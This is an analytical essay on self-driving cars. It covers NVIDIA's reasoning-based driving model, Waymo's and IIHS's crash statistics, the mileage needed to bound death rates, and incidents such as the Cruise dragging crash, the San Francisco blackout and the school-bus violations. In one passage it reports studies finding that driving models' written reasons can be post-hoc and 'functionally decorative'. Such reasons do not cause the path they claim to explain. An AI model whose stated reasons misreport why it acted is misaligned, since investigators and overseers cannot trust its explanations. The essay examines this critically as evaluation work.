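The simplest way to train a learned driver is imitation. Engineers give a neural network the camera images from one moment of a recorded journey, and the network outputs a path for the next few seconds. A training program measures how far this path is from the one the human driver took, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After enough recordings, the network slows the car at pedestrian crossings even though nobody has written a rule about them.

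Copying works less well for rare events. If one recording in a million shows a mattress falling off a lorry, a set of 10 million contains about ten such recordings, and a network that got only those ten wrong would still have an almost perfect average score. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA's paper on its own driving model, describes networks trained by imitation as brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where they have few examples to copy and a limited understanding of cause and effect.

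NVIDIA's answer is a model that writes down a reason before it produces a path. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images, processes language and outputs movements. The language part has learned from a great deal of material unrelated to driving, including facts about mattresses and badly loaded lorries. If the car can use that knowledge, it may not need thousands of recordings of falling mattresses.

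Other companies have built similar research models. Waymo's EMMA interprets the scene and predicts paths with a large language model that also accepts images. SimLingo, from the British company Wayve, achieved leading results on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark. *Alpamayo-R1* lists SimLingo among the models that mostly react without explicit reasoning. Poutine, which does write reasons, won a 2025 driving challenge that Waymo organised. Since models with and without written reasons have done well in benchmarks and competitions, NVIDIA has to show that the reasons help.

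### From a written reason to a path

The Alpamayo model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. Its language model writes a short reason for what the car should do. For the van parked before the crossing, it might write that the car should slow down because the van hides part of the crossing. A second network, the decoder, then uses the language model's internal record of the images, the motion and the reason to plan a path about six seconds long. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second of the path. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

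The model needs examples of reasons to learn from, but human drivers don't state their reasons as they drive. NVIDIA's annotators therefore inferred them from recordings. An annotator watched two seconds of video, ending about half a second before the car changed its behaviour, and listed anything that might affect the driver's decision. Then the annotator watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's manoeuvre from a fixed list, and wrote a reason using only things that were visible beforehand. This corrected a fault in older datasets, where some of the reasons given were sunny weather or events that had not happened yet. People produced or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

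In the last stage of training, the model tries out answers and earns rewards for the quality of its reasoning, the agreement between its reasoning and its path, and the quality of the path. Another large AI model judges the reasoning.

NVIDIA compared the result with a version that produces only a path. Planning accuracy improved by up to 12 per cent on difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, where the car's own movements change what it sees next, the car left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These are relative figures from NVIDIA's own tests. A 35 per cent reduction could mean that the car leaves the road in 13 per cent of runs instead of 20, or in 1.3 per cent instead of 2, and only the car with the lower rates would be close to ready for public roads.

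The fixed list contains 15 manoeuvres, such as yielding, changing lanes and moving over slightly within the lane. It has no entry for using a kerb as a brake on an icy hill, and the annotators discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving. The written reasons therefore describe ordinary, competent driving. The decoder can produce any sequence of accelerations and curves, including ones outside the list. But nothing in this training teaches the model to explain an improvised manoeuvre of the kind Bringsjord and Sen have in mind.

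### Commentary or cause?

Bringsjord and Sen want a car to justify its actions, but a sensible explanation alongside a decision isn't enough to justify it. NVIDIA's annotators know what the driver did and look for a good reason among the things in view. The driver may have slowed down for some other reason, or out of habit. The model therefore learns to write what a reasonable observer would say, which may not be why the driver acted.

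This stage of training rewarded agreement between the model's reasons and its actions, and improved their consistency by 37 per cent. But a model can get the reward either by choosing a path that follows from its reasons or by giving reasons that fit the path it was already going to take, so the improvement doesn't settle whether the reasons determine the path.

The model's design also leaves the question open. Alpamayo's decoder has access to the written reason, so the reason can affect the path. But it also has access to the images and the car's motion, which may be enough to produce the path without the reason. In some other models, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. A practical reason for this design is that long written reasoning is too slow for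 a moving car.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the reason, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the path changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports such a test on two models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo 1.5 (a later version of NVIDIA's model), and describes their written reasons as "functionally decorative". The researchers inserted contradictory reasons into the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. Removing the reason altogether also barely changed the path. The researchers found that the reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any version of the test, and a little on OpenREAD once they removed the images.

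This result is partly welcome, because a car that keeps to what its cameras show is better than one that accelerates towards a child because somebody inserted a false sentence. But if removing the reason makes no difference to the path, the reason did not produce the path. Two models are a small sample, and other designs may do better. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a useful check for them. It removes from the image an object that the reason mentions, then has the model produce a new reason and path. If the stated reason for braking was a cyclist and the car brakes in the same way after the cyclist is removed, the cyclist did not cause the braking.

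Training on reasons may still have improved the driving. A network that learns to name a parked van as a hazard may represent vans more usefully, even if the reasons it states on the road don't affect its decisions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. In the paper's human evaluation of a leading driving model, better reasons did not consistently accompany better paths. The paper's training method raised faithfulness by 4 per cent over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions, and by 18 per cent over training that only reduces errors in the path.

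The logicians' complaint is correct on this point. If a theorem prover derives "brake" from the premise that a child is in the road, deleting the premise removes that proof, so the explanation can't be disconnected from the decision in this way. An investigator who reads Alpamayo's sentence after a crash learns what a reasonable observer might have said, but would need further experiments to find out why the car acted as it did.

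### Waymo's record

People can judge a self-driving car by its record without examining the reasons for its decisions. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. The figures to the end of June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark is the crash rate of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes per mile, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

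| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate, calculated from Waymo's percentages. The ranges reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count, with the human rate taken as exact. Even so, chance can't explain differences this large, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark.

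Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because American drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. It divides the reported rate by 0.68, which gives 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 per cent lower, not 82 per cent. Waymo concedes that the national estimate may not fit every city. It doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, which probably favours the human drivers in the comparison.

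Waymo's cars avoid the largest number of injury crashes at junctions, where they had 15 compared with a benchmark of 404. The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, where they had 88 compared with a benchmark of 169. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but it can do much less to prevent the car from being hit from behind.

### An outside check

Readers may distrust a company's assessment of its own product, so a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, carries extra weight. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024 with police records of human drivers' crashes.

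Deciding what counts as a crash was difficult because federal rules at the time required companies to report almost any contact, while people often don't report a dented bumper. The researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, with a human driving or without a real crash. For the remaining 736, they read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the company's name on the door and the cost of damaged sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

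Researchers judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes were or might have been serious enough to report. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

The result depends heavily on that judgement. The sample contains 372 driverless Waymo incidents. Counting all of them would give about 7.4 per million miles, over 80 per cent above the human rate, but it would unfairly compare every Waymo scrape with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. Counting only the 25 that the researchers considered clearly reportable would give 0.5 per million miles, 88 per cent below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful cases as well as the clear ones, which was the more cautious of the two reasonable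 options.

In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on which area the human rate covers. Waymo's rate there was only 35 per cent lower than the human rate, but the human figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. For injury crashes, the regional human rate in the IIHS data is about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's own benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the benchmark's focus on busy districts. The same correction raises the regional rate to about 1.9. Waymo's latest San Francisco figure of 0.67 is roughly 64 per cent below that, compared with 90 per cent below its own benchmark.

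Injury figures also favour Waymo's cars because they often drive empty. Of the 64 vehicles, 31 had nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This is good support for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

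The study had too little data on some groups. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset shows a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists, but the IIHS has not yet checked this result.

The check is also not fully independent. The researchers had to use mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and two of them had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that files reports. But a company's mix can look normal even if its cars crash far too often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless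 cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who considers the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but the federal data too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### The average driver and the careful one

Both comparisons use the average for all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British law and the new international rules set a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers had half as many crashes as the average, or 2.03 per million miles on the IIHS measure, Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 37 per cent lower. A careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average to match Waymo.

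Newer cars have better brakes and safety systems, but that explains very little of the gap in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study which found that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

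Nobody can measure the crash rate of careful drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo therefore also uses a computer model of such a driver, which it calls NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers can put the model and the driving software into the same dangerous situation in simulation and compare their responses.

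For example, suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 30 km/h. An attentive driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared travels 6.7 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking, so she stops just short of the child. A distracted driver who starts braking half a second later hits the child at about 26 km/h. Software that also hits the child would fail a comparison with the attentive driver but might pass one with the distracted driver.

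Such a test judges the response once the danger has appeared. If engineers start the model at the speed the car was already doing, the test can't show that a careful driver would have approached the crossing more slowly, as the European rules require. Engineers also choose the model's reaction time and braking force, as they do in RSS, and a reference driver that reacts slowly is easy to beat.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the sample consists only of crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include crashes that only a machine would cause.

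### How many miles it takes to say something about deaths

In 2016, when driverless cars had driven very few miles, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The method is the same as for the 1,000 clean runs through a junction. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles without a death we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

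American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now just short of the first figure, but distance alone doesn't show that the cars meet the standard. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result in the places where it drives.

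The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles they drove up to the end of 2024, and the researchers found none. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about one time in three, so this result was only weak evidence that Waymo was safer.

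Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet with that rate would have one or none less than 2 per cent of the time, so a total that low would be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. It would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo counts deaths as serious injuries, so at most about three of its counted crashes can have been fatal, although the count leaves out cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. Three would be half the expected number, but with so few crashes the difference could be luck.

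Proving that a car meets the far stricter target set by Mobileye's researchers would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Waymo's total was over 220 million miles at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, Waymo would need around 150 years to drive 30 billion miles.

### New software, new cities

These calculations assume that the driver stays the same. Waymo changes its software regularly and combines the miles from all versions. It argues that researchers have long done this for other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles make up a large part of the total. The combined record is a reasonable way to measure how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it doesn't separately measure the safety of the current version, which is what someone about to get into a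 car wants to know.

Suppose the fleet drives 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and then an update doubles the rate for the next 20 million. The first period has about 168 crashes and the second about 27, so the combined rate rises only from 0.67 to 0.72. The published reduction would hardly change, even though the updated cars have injury crashes twice as often.

An analyst who looked at the last 20 million miles separately would do better. The old version should have about 13 injury crashes in that distance, so 27 would be a clear warning. At Waymo's present scale, the analyst can use frequent events like these to monitor a new version within weeks, but deaths are too rare for that. Twenty million miles without a death shows only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about seven times the human rate in the IIHS data. So the analyst has to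 assume that a version with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. That is plausible when minor and fatal crashes differ only in speed, but less so for a rare fault that ordinary traffic never triggers.

An update also reaches many cars at once. A network that misreads a new road sign will misread it in every car that runs it, whereas one person's mistake is usually not shared by other drivers. The usual confidence intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent, so they would be too narrow if a single fault could cause dozens in one afternoon.

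New cities raise a similar problem. In the IIHS study, Waymo had two reportable crashes in Austin in about 555,000 miles, a rate 3 per cent higher than human drivers'. With only two crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from almost 90 per cent lower to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. The good record from Phoenix carried over, but nobody could have established this from the early Austin data.

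Waymo points out that none of the five areas in its comparison gets much snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes it. We therefore can't tell from these figures how the cars would manage on Bringsjord's icy hill. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

### The logicians' reply

Bringsjord and Sen's objection to relying on tests applies to all of this, because 3/*n* never reaches zero. More miles lower the highest rate of unknown failures consistent with the evidence, but they don't identify the next failure or show that there won't be one. A proof can rule out a whole class of failures before any car is driven, if its assumptions hold.

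Nobody has shown that formally verifying a self-driving car's planner saves lives on roads. The relevant evidence would be a comparison of crash rates between cars with a verified planner and similar cars without one, but no published comparison of this kind has come to light. A proof that a car never enters an occupied junction would save few lives if most people died in other ways, or if the car's main problem was failing to see the junction. Waymo's record, by contrast, covers crashes from every cause, including those that no designer thought to put in a specification.

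But that record reflects more than the neural networks. Waymo's cars also have explicit checks on every path and remote assistants, whom the company credits with part of its ability to expand safely. The crash rate measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how many of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided would have happened without the checks. It is therefore not evidence that a learned driver can do without rules.

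Waymo also argues against waiting for perfection. It cites a RAND modelling study in which introducing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than holding them back for years until they were much safer. This is a strong argument against keeping learned drivers off the road until somebody has verified their software from the operating system up, since people would go on being hurt in the meantime. The argument doesn't apply to adding a proved check to a car that is already driving, because that requires no delay.

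## How often driving demands invention

Bringsjord and Sen's argument depends on how often a car meets a problem that nobody prepared it for. Crash rates count failures without showing what would have prevented them. Regulators and companies have described some failures in more detail, and these accounts are a better guide to how often this happens. To use them, we need to distinguish problems that require invention from those that require better perception or a clearer rule.

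### What makes a problem a MacGyver problem

Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz offer a criterion in *The MacGyver Test*. They describe an agent by the states it can perceive, the actions it can take and the effects of those actions. Let *W* be everything the agent's sensors and body would allow, and let Σ be the part of *W* that it knows about now. In a MacGyver problem, the agent can reach its goal in *W* but not in Σ.

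Suppose a robot has to tighten a screw and its screwdriver is missing. It knows only that screwdrivers turn screws, so no sequence of actions it knows will tighten the screw. If it discovers that a coin fits the slot, Σ grows and the problem becomes an ordinary planning task. If the screw sits in a deep recess, the robot also has to discover that it can hold the coin with pliers.

Bringsjord's descent of the icy hill meets this criterion. He already knew how to steer, and he added a new effect of steering: turning into the kerb and snowbank would stop the car.

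But the definition also covers problems that need no inventiveness. Σ can grow when an agent makes an observation or receives advice, so a car that asks a remote assistant whether a road is open may solve a MacGyver problem without inventing anything. The definition is also relative to the software. A dark traffic light is a MacGyver problem for a car whose engineers forgot about power cuts, and an ordinary one after the next update. To judge real incidents, we can separate four things that a car may need to do:

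- recognise the situation, such as a bus with flashing lights
- apply a rule or exception that its designers already know
- infer something it can't see, such as a child behind a van
- invent a new means, as Bringsjord did with the kerb

Only situations that require a new manoeuvre support the claim that a car must be creative. If a car could have avoided the harm with a manoeuvre it already had, it didn't need to invent one.

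### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

Cruise's robotaxi detected a person and stopped, but it classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over while the woman was still underneath (Fortune, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent found several errors behind this decision. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

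Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but here the car only had to stay where it was. Most human drivers would at least get out and look if a person had just been in front of the car and was no longer visible. To determine that it should stay, the car had to recognise what kind of crash it had been in and infer that the person might be underneath.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. A federal safety recall followed, and General Motors shut down Cruise's taxi service.

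### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. These requests piled up during the blackout, and cars waited for answers. Fortune (2025) describes videos of some stopped in the middle of junctions.

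More than 1,500 Waymo cars were stuck for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders. By Waymo's count, its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

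The cars had coped well early in the blackout, and a calculation shows how the situation could change so quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, and 70 assistants take half a minute to answer each request. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars ask at one signal in ten, about 49 requests arrive each minute, and hardly any car has to wait for an assistant to become free. If they ask at every signal, the assistants can't keep up, and each car crosses a junction only about once every 7 minutes (1,000/140), including about 5 minutes standing still.

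The cars already had the right rule and needed only to apply it with fewer requests. Waymo suspended its service that evening and directed the cars to pull over and park. It later supplied them with information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, and revised its emergency procedures. Koopman told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure". This seems right, because a request that is harmless from one car caused trouble when hundreds of cars made it at once.

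Even with the fix, the cars still depend on remote help. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, they could not have received any assistance if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication.

### Passing stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety. The cars had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended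 to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car drove on.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The car only had to stay where it was. It had two sensible rules, but it gave the wrong one priority. In the deontic notation used earlier for the broken-down van, the correct ranking is:

- *r1*: bus signals active ⇒ O stay
- *r2*: blocking a priority vehicle ⇒ O move
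- *r1* defeats *r2*

By 17 November, Waymo had updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that it no longer prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for the bus.

This incident is the logicians' best evidence among those covered here. The software had features for priority vehicles before August without behaving this way, and a change to the prediction component triggered the behaviour. A runtime monitor with the explicit ranking would have stopped the car from moving, whatever the new predictions were. A model checker could also have found the conflict in advance if its model had allowed the prediction component to give any output.

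Both methods assume that the car has detected that the bus's signals are active. A Waymo car in Austin asked a remote assistant about this on 12 January 2026, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, which the NTSB describes only as passenger vehicles, also passed the bus.

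The ranking wouldn't have helped here, because the car was acting on a false answer that the signals were off. It needed someone or something to recognise that they were active. A designer could require the car to wait until its own sensors show that the signals are off, even if an assistant says they already are, but a sensor error could then leave it behind a parked bus for a long time.

It is not yet clear whether the November update solved the problem. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

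### Cars at emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter doesn't identify companies or describe individual incidents. KQED reports one example from March, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

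The regulator considers emergency scenes common enough to prepare for, writing that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". A car that recognises flares across a road can usually stop before them or take another route, using manoeuvres it already has.

Making way for an ambulance is harder. If one comes up behind a driverless taxi in a street with parked cars on both sides and a red light ahead, the taxi might have to edge through the light, turn into a driveway or mount the kerb. Human drivers usually work out what to do without instructions. Engineers could program each manoeuvre in advance, but a crowded street might still require a combination nobody had thought of. Without details of the incidents, we can't rule out that some of the cars needed to improvise.

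Often the car would only need to understand a person telling it what to do. In its slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco complained that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation at the scene are much faster than the companies' substitutes. The city's fire department said at the hearing on the blackout that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they do, the remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

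Regulators have since concentrated on these practical problems. NHTSA has started work on national performance standards and on its first major safety guidance for driverless cars since 2017, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. In September, the Department of Transportation published a strategy that announces a first step towards rules on performance but creates no new obligations. The same month, California passed a law, most of which takes effect in July 2028. Its main provisions include technicians who can attend incidents in person, warnings to local governments when a whole system fails, and local penalties for blocking emergency operations, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). An earlier California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line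 on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

In October, NHTSA also proposed a standard for cyan lamps that would identify driverless cars, partly to help police and firefighters. The lamps would be optional, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

### Counting what the cars needed

The count should also include some other incidents from 2026. In a recall notice, NHTSA (2026) warns that on faster roads, Waymo's software might slow the car and then drive it into standing water. Another fault NHTSA describes could lead a car into a closed construction zone on a freeway, where it might continue at speed. A car that recognised the danger would only have had to stop or stay out. While it worked on permanent fixes, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, tightening weather limits to address the flooding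 problem and restricting freeway driving to address the construction zone problem.

The remaining incident closely resembles the example of the child behind the van. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across a street from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a careful driver would have expected a hidden child and slowed down. NHTSA opened an investigation, and it has not yet been shown whether the car should have been going more slowly. The table includes this case among those that required inference.

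| Incident | Recognise | Apply a rule | Infer the unseen | Invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, 2023 | yes | | yes | |
| Blackout, 2025 | | yes | | |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | | yes | yes | |
| School bus, January 2026 | yes | | | |
| Emergency scenes | yes | yes | | unclear |
| Standing water | yes | | | |
| Closed construction zones | yes | | | |
| Child in Santa Monica | | | yes | |

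The school bus incidents of autumn 2025 also count under inference because the cars misjudged what the bus was about to do. In total, recognition appears five times, and rules and inference appear three times each. No incident clearly required invention.

These eight entries are a small sample, and two of them describe faults rather than single events. Even if the sample were random and none of the entries required invention, the true share requiring it could be as high as about 31 per cent, since 0.69^8 is about 0.05. But the sample is not random. We know about these failures because somebody was hurt, a police officer wrote a ticket, a resident filmed a stalled car or a company filed a recall. If a car gets stuck at an obstacle that a more inventive driver would have got around and is towed away, the public may never hear about it. Companies also keep their cars away from places such as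 icy hills, where invention might be most useful. So the published record probably understates the need for invention.

The companies also control much of the evidence. By the time Cruise briefed officials the day after its crash, more than 100 of its employees knew the car had dragged the woman. Cruise planned to let a video "speak for itself" and didn't mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

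### What the cars ask their remote assistants

The questions cars send to remote assistants would be much better evidence, because they include problems that end without harm. But figures on how often cars ask for help are scarce. In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and the company told CNBC that they needed help about every four to five miles. The companies Senator Markey (2026) questioned would not give him their figures. He called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on people and asked NHTSA to investigate.

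Waymo's staff numbers give only a rough upper limit on how often its cars request help, and the real rate could be far lower. If 70 assistants each took half a minute per request and never paused, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 for each of Waymo's 3,000 cars.

Even an exact rate of requests for assistance wouldn't show how often driving demands invention, because some requests don't call for any. The car in Austin needed its assistant to recognise a signal, and at a dark junction the cars requested confirmation of a rule they already had. A regulator could learn more by taking a random sample of requests and recording whether the assistant supplied a fact, a rule or a new plan. If new plans were common, that would support Bringsjord and Sen's claim, although the creativity would come from the human assistants.

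### Common sense written as rules

Several of the incidents required a car to draw an obvious conclusion from information it already had, and some researchers want to use logic to do this. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) accept that machine learning is good at observing the car's surroundings, but argue that the car should use common-sense reasoning to make driving decisions. They aim to simulate the mind of a human driver.

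Kothawade and colleagues use answer set programming. An engineer writes rules, and a solver searches for a set of conclusions that satisfies every rule and contains only conclusions the rules support. The expression "not *p*" holds when the rules give no way to derive *p*. A program can therefore treat a lane as open by default and drop that conclusion when the car detects an obstacle. The solver they use, s(CASP), starts from a question such as "should the car brake?" and works backwards through the rules. The rules it uses serve as an explanation of the answer.

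An engineer might write this rule for what a car does after a collision:

pull over ← collision, not person underneath

If the sensors don't detect anyone under the car, "not person underneath" holds and the car pulls over. This would repeat Cruise's mistake. Answer set programming also has a stronger form of negation, −*p*, which requires a reason to conclude that *p* is false:

pull over ← collision, −person underneath

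Now the car stays where it is until something shows that nobody is underneath. The engineer could instead keep the original rule and add the missing piece of common sense:

person underneath ← person struck, not person visible elsewhere

These rules are short and easy to inspect, and they cover what a human driver would immediately think of. But the last one works only if the car detects that it has struck a person, and Cruise's car had misclassified the collision. An engineer could relax the condition to "a person was in front of the car just before the collision", since the car had detected someone. The car would then sometimes stay in the road unnecessarily, but that is a minor drawback.

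Kothawade and colleagues say that the decisions of their system, AUTO-DISCERN, will always be correct "provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct". This condition was not met in most of the incidents in the table. The inputs were wrong when a car or an assistant failed to recognise something, and the modelling was wrong when Waymo's software gave priority to moving out of a school bus's way. AUTO-DISCERN does not appear to have been tested on these incidents, so it is unknown whether its rules would have prevented any of them.

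Answer set programming is also better suited to rules and inference than to invention. A solver can combine known actions in a sequence that nobody had planned, but it can't use an effect that its rules don't imply. It could find Bringsjord's way down the icy hill only if its rules included enough physics to imply that a kerb can stop a sliding car. Logic is therefore most useful for the ordinary reasoning that these incidents required, rather than the creativity on which Bringsjord and Sen base their argument.

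### Is it enough to stop and ask?

A car might not need to solve unusual problems if it can detect when it is in a situation it can't handle. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that regulators should test whether a car recognises situations outside its "normal playbook", takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. This approach would cover problems that nobody has foreseen, including the icy hill, without requiring the car to be creative.

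But the car first has to notice that something is wrong. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Cruise's car registered any uncertainty about its classification of the crash, or that the cars that drove past school buses in autumn 2025 registered any about whether the buses were in the way. A car that assigns high confidence to a mistaken plan won't request help. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that recognising a MacGyver problem can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. A car can avoid that computation by stopping whenever it hasn't found an acceptable plan within, say, half a second, but this rule won't stop a car whose bad plan looks acceptable.

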